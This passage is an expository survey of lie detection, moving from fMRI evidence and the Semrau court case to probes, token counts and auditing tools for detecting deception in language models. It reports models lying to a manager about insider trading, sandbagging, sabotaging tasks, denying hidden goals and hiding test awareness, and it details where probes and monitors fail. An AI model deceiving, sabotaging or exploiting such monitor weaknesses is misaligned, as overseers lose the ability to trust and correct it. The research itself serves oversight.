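With the midpoint threshold, the last term is 0.79/0.21, or about 3.7. This raises the odds of guilt among the employees from 50:950 to about 1:5. If detectives instead test a suspect they already think is as likely to be guilty as innocent, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3.7:1, a 79% chance of guilt. The same test is therefore much more informative when there is other evidence against a suspect than when it is used to screen a workforce.

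### What scientists and courts made of brain scans

In 2014 Martha Farah, Anthony Wagner and colleagues pooled the fMRI studies of deception. According to a summary by Wagner and colleagues, the analysis covered 321 peaks of activity from 28 comparisons in 23 studies. Several regions, mainly in the frontal and parietal cortex, showed increased activity during lies more often than chance would predict. But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies, and the regions that recurred also contribute to planning, working memory, attention and holding back a response, whether or not someone is lying.

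Wagner and colleagues also point out that most studies compared averages over many people and trials, and few reported how often a scan misses lies or mistakes truths for lies. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues did look at individuals in one experiment and detected every case of deception, but accuracy fell to 33% after participants learned to imperceptibly move a finger or toe in response to some of the irrelevant items as a countermeasure.

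US courts had already faced these questions in the case of Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of billing public health insurance for more expensive services than the psychiatrists had performed. Semrau said that the billing codes were confusing and that he had billed in good faith, and he offered a brain scan as evidence.

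Steven Laken, head of Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection, ran the scans in late 2009 and early 2010. Semrau passed a scan about the billing codes but failed a second about separate charges for a medical test. Laken blamed fatigue and repeated that scan with shorter questions later in the day, and Semrau passed. Retesting only after a failure gives liars an extra chance. If a liar has a 10% chance of passing a scan, allowing a second attempt raises it to 19%.

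The question format also shows why specificity matters. In the scanner, a display told Semrau whether to answer each question about the charges truthfully or with a lie. If told to be truthful, an innocent man would honestly deny fraud, but a guilty man who kept to his story would be lying when he gave the same denial. If brain activity depended on following the instruction rather than on whether the answer was true, both men would produce the same result.

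The *Amended Report and Recommendation* (2010) from the US District Court for the Western District of Tennessee advised excluding the fMRI scans. The magistrate judge noted that three of Laken's research collaborators had written in 2008 that fMRI was not ready for real-world lie detection. In their laboratory studies, participants typically pretended to steal a ring or watch and could earn about $50 if nobody detected the lie.

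Semrau's trial went ahead without the scans, and a jury convicted him of three counts of fraud. On appeal, Judge Stranch (2012), writing for a unanimous court in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, upheld both the conviction and the exclusion of the scans. The court applied the rule that expert evidence must rest on reliable methods, and objected that researchers had not fully examined the technique in real-world settings. Semrau's test also differed from the published ones. For instance, he was 63, while Laken's studies had covered people aged 18 to 50.

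Laken had testified that the method had "a huge false positive problem", with truthful people appearing to lie 60 to 70% of the time. In one study, it correctly classified only 6% of truth-tellers. Yet his report on Semrau's last scan described such a pass as 100% accurate "in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". This description assumes that the person is truthful, which was the point in dispute. To judge what Semrau's pass meant, a jury would need to know how often liars pass.

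Laken also conceded that the result applied to all of Semrau's answers together, so Semrau could have lied in some of the most important ones. And a scan could at best show what Semrau believed while he was in the scanner, years after he sent the bills. The court also held the evidence inadmissible under a rule that lets judges exclude evidence whose risks outweigh its value. It did so partly because the prosecution had not known about the test beforehand and so could not suggest questions or watch.

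The appeal judges decided only whether the trial court had acted within its discretion, not whether the science was sound, and they could not consider research published after the hearing. In a passage reproduced in Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, they accept that a later technology might be reliable enough to admit. A month earlier, in the murder trial of Gary Smith, a Maryland judge had reached a similar result under a different rule, which allows a method only if scientists in the field generally accept it. The judge found that they did not.

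## Reading truth and deception from a language model's activations

Lee and colleagues gave each voxel in a brain scan a weight and added up the weighted activity to get a score for telling lies from truths. An activation probe does the same with a language model's activations. Researchers have much more data for fitting a probe, because they can have a model answer thousands of questions and record its activations almost without noise. As with brains, they still have to find out what the score responds to and whether it works on examples not used to fit it.

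### Fitting a probe

The researcher first collects texts with a known label, say honest or deceptive, runs each one through the model and saves the vector h at a chosen layer. The probe consists of a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a constant b. It turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h. Researchers fit the probe by adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the deceptive texts and close to 0 for the honest ones. They usually use logistic regression, often with a penalty on large weights, because a probe with several thousand weights can otherwise fit a few hundred texts perfectly and still fail on new ones. They then choose a value of p above which a text counts as deceptive, and test the probe on new texts. An answer has one vector for every token, so some researchers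 average the scores over the whole answer and others use only the last token.

Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers. In the training texts, honest answers average (0, 0) and deceptive ones average (1, 2), and each number varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. If there are as many honest answers as deceptive ones, the best probe has w = (1, 2) and b = −2.5. A deceptive answer at (1, 2) gets 1 + 4 − 2.5 = 2.5, and σ(2.5) is about 0.92. An honest answer at (0, 0) gets −2.5, and σ(−2.5) is about 0.08. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies both correctly.

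Now suppose that only the first number tracks deception, while the second rises whenever the model plays a character. In the training texts, the model happened to play a character in every deceptive answer and in none of the honest ones, so the probe gave the second number twice the weight of the first. An honest answer in character, at (0, 2), scores 0.82, which is a false alarm. A deceptive answer out of character, at (1, 0), scores 0.18, so the probe misses the deception. Testing the probe on more texts like the training texts would not reveal the fault.

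### Probes for truth and probes for deception

Some probes are trained to detect whether a statement is true, and others to detect whether the speaker is being deceptive. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes a training example in which a model processes the statement that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth, once after being told to pretend to be honest and once after being told to pretend to be dishonest. A deception probe should score the two copies differently, but a truth probe should score them the same because the statement is equally true in both. A truth probe might also flag a false sentence that a user typed, before the model has written anything, and it would not flag a statement that is true but misleading, like Mary's.

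Early work tried to detect truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. On topics left out of the training, it was right 71 to 83% of the time on average, depending on the language model.

Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It takes each claim in two versions, x<sup>+</sup>, which says that the claim is true, and x<sup>−</sup>, which says that it is false. If p is the probability that a version is correct, the two probabilities should add up to 1. The method looks for a probe that makes the following quantity small across many claims:

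L = [p(x<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − p(x<sup>−</sup>))]<sup>2</sup> + [min(p(x<sup>+</sup>), p(x<sup>−</sup>))]<sup>2</sup>.

The first term is the consistency condition. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would satisfy it perfectly, so the second term penalises scores near 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give an L of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activation of each version, so the probe could not just detect whether the text contained "true" or "false".

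A method that needs no labels is attractive for claims that no human can check. But scores of 0.1 and 0.9 satisfy the formula just as well as 0.9 and 0.1, so somebody has to work out which end of the scale means "true". Other properties besides truth also reverse when a claim is negated. If most people believe a claim, most people disbelieve its denial, so a probe that tracked popular opinion would also have a low L.

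Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both methods in 2023 and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. A probe that registers only whether the words of a statement go together, as the N400 did in Fischler's experiment, would fail in this way. High accuracy on plain statements therefore doesn't show that a probe detects truth.

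### From pretended dishonesty to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to reach a goal. They trained their main probe only on pairs like the one about the blue whale. For every example, they inserted a true statement as the model's answer and left out its last five tokens, so that the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely. The training data therefore included an instruction that made deception likely but no deception itself.

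Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta. They read its activations after layer 22 and averaged the probe's scores over each answer. They then tested the probe on answers the model wrote itself.

| Test | What the model was doing | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Playing a person with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
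| Insider trading, report | Telling its manager about a trade based on an illegal tip | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | Answering the manager's direct question about the tip | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Following an instruction to answer dangerous science questions wrongly | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

Of the four tests, the insider trading test comes closest to a chosen lie. The model acted as a trading assistant under pressure to make money, and it traded on an insider tip in a quarter of the runs. It often hid this without being told to, and when the manager asked directly, it kept to its false account 96% of the time. The AUC of 0.974 is therefore based on only 24 honest answers.

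The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the model's answers to everyday requests unrelated to deception would score above it. At that threshold, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers.

This detection rate depends heavily on which layer the probe reads. When the researchers read the activations two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive answers about insider trading, because their scores no longer stood out from the highest scores for everyday answers. The AUC alone would not have revealed this failure, since the probe could still separate honest from deceptive answers reasonably well within each test.

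Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that a reader of the whole transcript could usually see the deception without a probe. Before giving the false answer, the model often wrote out its plan in its reasoning, for example that it had to avoid raising suspicion. The probe's score also rose before the false answer, but the probe could have been detecting an intention to deceive or responding to a sentence about avoiding suspicion.

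### What else raises the score

Honest answers in the four tests scored much higher than everyday answers, and many passed the threshold. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore applies to ordinary conversations, not to situations where a model has a reason to lie but doesn't. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe responds partly to whether the situation involves deception at all. Similarly, a polygraph can flag innocent suspects because they react to being questioned about a crime.

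A similar probe on Mistral-7B, a small open model, responded to much more than lying. It was trained on facts and lies, and it separated new facts from new lies well. But its scores also indicated dishonesty for fiction, correct computer code and a simple subtraction problem about spending "qubiots" instead of dollars. When the experimenter supplied the answer to "Do you like dogs?", the probe scored "No" as dishonest but not "Yes". The probe may have learned to distinguish the recall of familiar facts from everything else a model does.

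Adding fiction to the training data, with the same label as honest facts, stopped the false alarms about fiction but not those about reasoning questions. Lee and colleagues' correction for selfishness had the same limit.

Training a model to give wrong answers creates another confound. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five small models, training one further on a small set of correct answers and the other on a small set of plausible wrong ones. In four of the five models, a probe could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly within the first few layers, and it did nearly as well on questions from a different test.

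When Zolfaghari reworded the original questions, however, the AUC fell to near chance. The direction the probe had found was tied to the phrasing. A control experiment also showed that fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations whatever the training examples contain, and a probe can detect that trace with an AUC of 0.99 or more. Zolfaghari found that this trace was largely separate from the signal related to wrong answers, but a study that compares a model trained to lie with one that was not fine-tuned could easily confuse the two. Zolfaghari does not claim that the "dishonest" versions still represented the right answer, so they may have been wrong without lying.

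### One direction or many

A linear probe looks along one direction, given by w. If a model represented deception along a single direction, a good probe for one kind of lie should work for others. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, tested whether removing the direction removes the information. They asked models to write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained a probe to tell the arguments apart. Then they deleted the probe's direction from every vector,

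h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] × w,

and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes did no better than chance, which took about 20 rounds in a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

The count does not mean that these models represent 100 kinds of deception, because repeated probing can find several directions even when the groups differ along a single line. In the two-number example, the averages of the two groups differ by (1, 2). If the second number has twice the variance of the first, the best weights are (1, 1), because doubling the variance halves the second weight. Deleting that direction leaves a difference of (−0.5, 0.5) between the averages, which a second probe will find. With thousands of numbers and a limited set of texts, this can go on for many rounds.

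The experiment does show that many different probes can work on the same data. Their accuracy was near chance in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 70 to 80% in larger models, and above 90% in a larger model trained to reason before answering. Boxo and colleagues doubt that writing a wrong argument on request is true deception. The probes may also have detected whether the answer was true rather than whether the model was being deceptive, since the arguments labelled deceptive were the ones for false answers.

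If many directions fit the training data, a probe's performance on other data depends on which direction it uses. Yoo and Skapars (*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, 2026) studied this with the four tests that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used, but on a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. They trained a probe on the role-play answers alone, and its AUC was 0.874 for the follow-up question about insider trading, 0.706 for the report and 0.606 for sandbagging.

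Probes trained directly on each of these tests reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Yoo and Skapars split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 100. They then searched these for a small set that would make the role-play probe transfer. With about 15 components, the AUC for the insider trading report rose to 0.929, and with about 14, the AUC for sandbagging rose to 0.832. This is like finding the first number in the toy example and dropping the second.

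That search used labelled examples from the new setting, which a developer worried about an unknown form of deception would not have. A probe restricted to the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the original. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe what each component seemed to represent and rate how general it sounded. Keeping the 19 best-rated components raised the AUC to 0.881 for the report but only to 0.662 for sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested one small model and one training set, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty would remain in a larger model.

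### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

A probe is most useful when reading the text isn't enough. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and tested them on such cases. They avoided the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes are false. In most training examples, the conversation exposes the falsehood. For instance, a model gives a wrong answer, a user asks whether it answered accurately, and the model replies "Yes".

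They compared four kinds of probe. The simplest averaged the scores of linear probes at several layers. The most complex, the axial probe, was a small neural network that combined activations from six layers and from all the tokens in the final exchange. In many tests the researchers appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in the reply themselves, and calculated

contrast = score with the false reply − score with the honest reply.

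If the subject of a conversation raises both scores equally, its effect cancels out in the contrast. A general tendency to score "No" higher than "Yes" remains, but it shifts every contrast by about the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

One set of tests involved sabotage, in which AI agents worked on an ordinary task while secretly following an instruction to do something the user hadn't asked for. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.987 on one collection of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. These differences look small, but at a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms to 1%, one of the richer probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen3.5 model's sabotage steps than the strongest outside text monitor did.

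The more complex probes did not always perform much better than the simpler ones. In most of the larger models, all four kinds had AUCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, a large open model, where the two most complex probes reached 0.98 and the average of linear probes reached 0.89. Performance also improved with more training data, and was still improving when the researchers had used all the data they had.

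To test detection on lies that a reader could not identify, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One made up citations when asked about AI safety. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, removed the written reasoning, and compared the denials. For five of the eight models, the AUC for separating false denials from true ones was between 0.904 and 0.997. When one model falsely denied a goal and another truthfully denied the same goal, the axial probe separated their denials with an AUC of 0.995.

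Each comparison addresses an alternative explanation that the other leaves open. The probe could separate two different models by detecting a trace of fine-tuning, but such a trace can't explain why one model's denials differ from each other. Denials within one model concern different goals, so the probe might be responding to the topic, but topic can't explain a difference between two models that deny the same goal.

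The researchers selected denials that a monitor had flagged as lies after reading the model's written reasoning, then deleted that reasoning so the probes had no access to it. This gave them trustworthy labels, but it leaves open whether the probes would work as well on lies that the model never states in its reasoning.

The hidden goals could also be detected without a probe. In every test, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the admitting and denying replies. A model that answers "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" may still give "No" a higher probability after a lie than after a truthful response. Across the eight models, this self-report, which uses the probabilities of two words and no activations, had a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. However, it did much worse than the probes at catching sabotage with few false alarms.

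The probe did poorly on one of the eight, a model trained to deliberately do badly at mathematics, with an AUC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial is not a lie. They support this by showing that the AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But the example also puts evidence of the goal in the text, which makes the denial the kind of falsehood the probe was trained on. If researchers can explain every miss by saying that the model did not believe its statement was false, they need a way to establish what the model believes without relying on the probe.

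Another model shows why it is hard to tell what a model believes. It steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but only 2% of its denials to free customers. A developer who tested only the free version would therefore have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, one that in a sense doesn't believe it has the goal.

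### Probes in daily use

A probe takes little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, and a linear probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token. This makes it suitable for checking everything a model does, with a more careful check of whatever it flags. Suppose that 100 of a million answers are deceptive, and a probe catches 95 of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, which is far too many to act on directly but only about a hundredth of the million that someone would otherwise have to review.

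OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Activation probes are "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a language-model reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also use tools that translate activations into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original. Researchers do not have to decide beforehand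 what to look for, as they do with a probe. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

The training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and a fluent description can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods. The descriptions also come with no threshold for flagging deception, so a developer who wants to use them as an alarm still has to measure how often they mislead.

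In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's need for such tools has grown as its models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey expects that monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may begin to miss more, and so considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

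## Concealed knowledge and extra computation in language models

An activation probe learns whatever separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones, and researchers then have to find out what that difference is. Other researchers start from a marker of deception in humans and look for its counterpart in a language model. People take longer to lie than to tell the truth, so a model might use more computation when it lies. People also respond more strongly to a detail they recognise, even while they deny knowing it, so a model's activations might reveal knowledge that it conceals in its answers.

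### Counting reasoning tokens

The number of reasoning tokens is the closest equivalent to response time in a model that reasons in writing. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use more of these tokens when they lie. They took the idea from research on cognitive load in people, since a liar has to find the truth, hold it back and choose something else to say.

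Three models, Gemma-4-e4b, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-3.5-9b, answered 210 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some questions asked the model to apply a rule to a case, some asked what most people think, and others asked what a person ought to do. Each model answered every question in three roles: a truth-teller, a liar, and a "bullshitter", who speaks without regard for whether the answer is true. The final data contain 11 to 20 answers per model for each combination of question and role.

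| Model | Tokens for truthful answers, compared with lies | Tokens for truthful answers, compared with answers that disregard truth | Correct answers when told to disregard truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

Lies took about 11% more tokens than truths in Gemma, twice as many in GPT-OSS and three times as many in Qwen. The Gemma figure understates the difference because it leaves out answers given without any reasoning, which made up 28% of Gemma's truthful answers but only 6% of its lies.

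The third role was meant as a control. Someone who doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out, so Morales and colleagues predicted that the models would use fewer tokens in this role than in either of the others. Instead, Gemma and GPT-OSS used about as many as when lying, and Qwen used 29% more.

The models also responded to the role differently. Gemma chose the correct option much less often than the 25% expected from random guessing, almost as if it were lying, while GPT-OSS chose it three times out of four. Yet both models used about as many tokens in the role as they did when lying.

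GPT-OSS's correct answers in this role must have taken extra tokens too. Its average for the role was 2.07 times its average for truthful answers. These are geometric means, which come from averaging logarithms. If the 76.1% of answers that were correct had needed no more tokens than ordinary truthful ones, the remaining 23.9% would have needed x times as many, where

x<sup>0.239</sup> = 2.07, so x ≈ 21.

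Outright lies needed only twice as many tokens, so a factor of 21 is hard to believe. GPT-OSS much more likely used extra tokens even when it gave the right answer. This suggests that an unusual role raises the token count whether or not the answer is false.

Morales and colleagues acknowledge that the control has its own flaw. Every question came with an instruction to think carefully, step by step, which is hard to reconcile with not caring whether the answer is true. GPT-OSS's reasoning sometimes included comments on this conflict, so some of the extra tokens may have gone into working out what the instructions meant.

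Morales and colleagues offer several explanations for why lying takes language models extra computation. In their written reasoning, the models often identified the correct answer, ruled it out and then chose among the other three options, sometimes looking for the most convincing one. A truth-teller has only one acceptable option, so it doesn't have to make this choice. The models also used tokens to work out what a liar would do and to check that their answer fitted the role. Finally, developers train these models to be honest, and Qwen's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the role was a test of its safety guidelines. The evidence for all these explanations comes from selected passages, because the researchers did not systematically analyse the reasoning.

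A task that the model answers truthfully could separate some of these explanations. If the question were "Which of these options is not the correct answer?", the model would have to find the correct answer, rule it out and choose among the other three, but its reply would be true. If that took as many tokens as lying, the marker would reflect the selection process rather than deception.

Even if lying reliably changed the average number of reasoning tokens, a monitor would still have trouble identifying individual lies, because it sees one answer at a time and questions differ in how much reasoning they need. Examiners have the same problem with response times. Morales and colleagues did not test whether the token count can identify individual lies. The count's main advantage is that using it requires little access to the model. OpenAI, for example, hides its models' raw reasoning from customers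 but reports how many reasoning tokens they used.

It is also uncertain how closely reasoning tokens correspond to human effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared token counts with people's response times on questions about the best explanation for something. Longer questions took people longer to answer, but GPT-OSS-120B's token counts were still strongly related to response times after the analysis removed the effect of length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general correspondence, although one model used more tokens on the items that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the token count a coarse proxy for computational cost, partly because a model may use its layers differently from one token to the next.

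### When nobody tells the model to lie

The models in Morales and colleagues' experiment lied because they were instructed to. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether 18 models would mislead without being asked to. Each model played a game for points in which it chose between two actions and sent the other player a message about its choice. All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions. Eleven did so more often when the other player had yet to move and could still be misled.

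Four of the models wrote out their reasoning, and all four wrote more of it before a misleading message. These messages are closer to chosen lies than anything in the role-play experiment. However, Taylor and Bergen made the comparison only after seeing the data, and they caution that it doesn't establish what the extra reasoning does. They suggest that training for honesty may conflict with training to reason well. A competitive game might also take more thought and make deception more worthwhile, so that long reasoning and lies would occur together even if lying took no extra effort.

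Longer reasoning can also make a model more honest. In *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), models chose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to correct a manager who praises them for a colleague's analysis. The researchers told the models to answer immediately or to reason first for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. The models recommended honesty more often after reasoning, and generally more often the longer they reasoned. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

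This is compatible with the results from the games, because here the researchers set the length of the reasoning, whereas in the games the models determined it. A model that tends to answer honestly might need more steps to arrive at a lie, but might also abandon the lie if it has to keep reasoning. Yuan and colleagues found that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, which supports the idea of an honest default. Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the activations changed deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse.

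Part of that asymmetry is to be expected, because the models chose the honest option about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, so a fresh attempt will usually be honest whatever the first one was. Yuan and colleagues partly address this by checking which option the model favoured after each sentence of its reasoning. In a sample with equal numbers of switches in each direction, the stretches of reasoning that favoured honesty still lasted longer. Whatever explains the asymmetry, a monitor that treated long reasoning as a sign of deception could flag models that were reasoning their way to an honest answer.

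### Candidate lies before the answer

Token counts miss any computation that a model doesn't write out. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct just before it began to answer. They told the model to lie in reply to simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. In every conversation, chat software inserts the same few template tokens between a question and its answer, to mark where the user's message ends and the model's begins.

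The researchers read the vectors at these positions with a technique called the logit lens. It takes the conversion into next-token probabilities that a model normally makes only after the last layer, and applies it to the vector h<sub>l</sub> at an earlier layer *l*:

p<sub>l</sub> = softmax(U h<sub>l</sub>),

where U is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. It can mislead, because training rewards good predictions only at the last layer.

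For the question about Australia, the late layers favoured "Canberra" at the question mark. At one of the template tokens that followed, their predictions varied between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last template token, the prediction was "Melbourne", which the model gave as its answer. Candidate answers also appear before the model's reply when it tells the truth, so their presence does not indicate lying.

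Better evidence comes from switching off parts of the model. The researchers turned off the step that transforms each vector separately, at the template tokens and in a few neighbouring layers at a time. When those layers were among roughly the first 15, the model became much worse at lying and often told the truth instead. The same change had little effect on truthful answers. Other interventions suggested that the template tokens take in the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layer 11 or 12, and that the result moves to the position that produces the answer around layer 13.

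A layer gathers information from earlier positions through attention heads, which are small units that work in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. Huan and colleagues searched for the head whose removal reduced lying most, then for the best second head to remove with it, and so on. With 12 heads switched off, the model gave wrong answers when told to lie about as rarely as when it was trying to answer correctly. The heads also affected longer answers. When told to make something up about Jeff Bezos, the model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads switched off it described the founder of Amazon.

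These heads may carry the instruction to lie without helping to construct the lie. If the instruction never reaches the answer, the model will answer a simple question correctly, as it usually does. Comparing lies with ordinary truthful answers can't rule this out, because those answers don't depend on a special instruction. Researchers could test this by asking the model to name an Australian city that is not the capital. If switching off the same 12 heads made the model answer "Canberra", the heads would be needed for more than lying.

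The activity at the template tokens resembles working memory in some ways. The vectors there combine the subject of the question, the instruction and several possible answers, and the model uses the result a moment later. Liars are thought to do something similar when they keep the truth in mind while composing a false reply.

But human working memory is limited, and the usual explanation of why lying takes mental effort depends on that limit. Huan and colleagues did not show that preparing a lie leaves a model less capacity for other tasks. Researchers could test this by adapting Liu and colleagues' experiment with shapes, having the model lie while it keeps track of a list and then testing its recall. Unrehearsed items fade from people's working memory within seconds, but the vectors do not fade this way, because the model stores information from every position and later positions can draw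 on it.

The amount of computation doesn't increase either, because the model passes the same few template tokens through the same 32 layers whether it lies or tells the truth. Huan and colleagues found that a model uses a fixed amount of computation differently when it lies, whereas Morales and colleagues found a model taking more steps, so one result doesn't confirm the other.

### Secrets in the activations

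A model can hide something without saying anything false, for example by refusing to answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three kinds of secret. One model hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. Another gave advice suited to a man or a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The third followed an encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing what it was.

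A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret. In ordinary conversations, the auditor usually did better when it also received information from the activations, such as the words that the logit lens found in a middle layer. When the researchers ran the same tools on the original models, which had not learned the secrets, the information barely helped the auditor. The one partial exception was the encoded instruction, because the original model could already decode some of it. This control makes it unlikely that the tools helped simply by giving the auditor plausible words to guess from.

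Reading the secret from the model's activations worked less reliably when someone asked for it directly. The model could refuse without retrieving the secret, so its activations contained the signal in only some conversations. An examiner therefore needs a question that makes the model use the secret. In a human CIT, the examiner shows the suspect the key item, so the suspect doesn't have to think of it unprompted.

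For two of the three secrets, the user's gender and the encoded instruction, the best method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This method needed no activations and gave the auditor a success rate above 90%. For the secret word, reading the activations worked best. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise during ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model than secrets taught in one short round of fine-tuning.

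### Traces of concealment in the text

An outside auditor often sees only a model's outputs and may not know which topic to ask about. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tested whether concealment leaves traces in text on unrelated subjects. They trained or prompted models to hide what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. They then trained a classifier on short stories by the models to identify which stories came from a model that was hiding something.

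On models trained to conceal knowledge, the classifier was correct about 98% of the time, even for new models and topics. But this training also made the models less fluent and more repetitive, so the classifier may have been detecting these side effects instead of concealment. Zolfaghari similarly found traces of fine-tuning in activations. In both cases, a detector can succeed by recognising how researchers made a model deceptive.

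An instruction to conceal barely affected the quality of the writing and was much harder to detect. For models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier was at most 73% accurate, even when it had trained on stories by the same model. It usually failed on models and topics it had not been trained on. Ten computer science students who had seen labelled examples were right 64% of the time but rarely agreed about particular stories.

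Detection also got worse as the models got larger, declining across six sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than guessing, even though it had trained on stories by the same model, and using a larger classifier didn't help.

Larger models may be better at hiding, as the paper's title suggests. They may also be better at following an instruction only where it applies. A model has no need to hide anything about athletes in a story about a dragon, so a capable one may write the story exactly as it would have without the instruction, leaving nothing in the text to detect. The results are a problem for auditors who rely on unrelated text, but they don't show whether the model's answers to questions about the hidden topic, or its activations, would contain traces of the concealment.

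### Denying an inserted concept

Researchers can also add a concept to a model's activations and test whether the model can detect it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. While the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, they added a vector for a concept such as "death" or "truth" to the activations in layers 21 to 42 of its 64 layers. They then stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

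The model almost always answered "no". The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an insertion and 0.3% with one. In the logit lens, however, "yes" became more probable after an insertion, starting at about layer 48. Its probability approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

When the researchers added a document arguing that models can examine their own internal states, the probability of "yes" after an insertion rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose only to 0.8%. They also asked the model to pick the inserted concept from a list of nine, and they read its choice at layer 62. With the most favourable wording, it identified "programming" and "death" in most cases but never "cats" or "bread".

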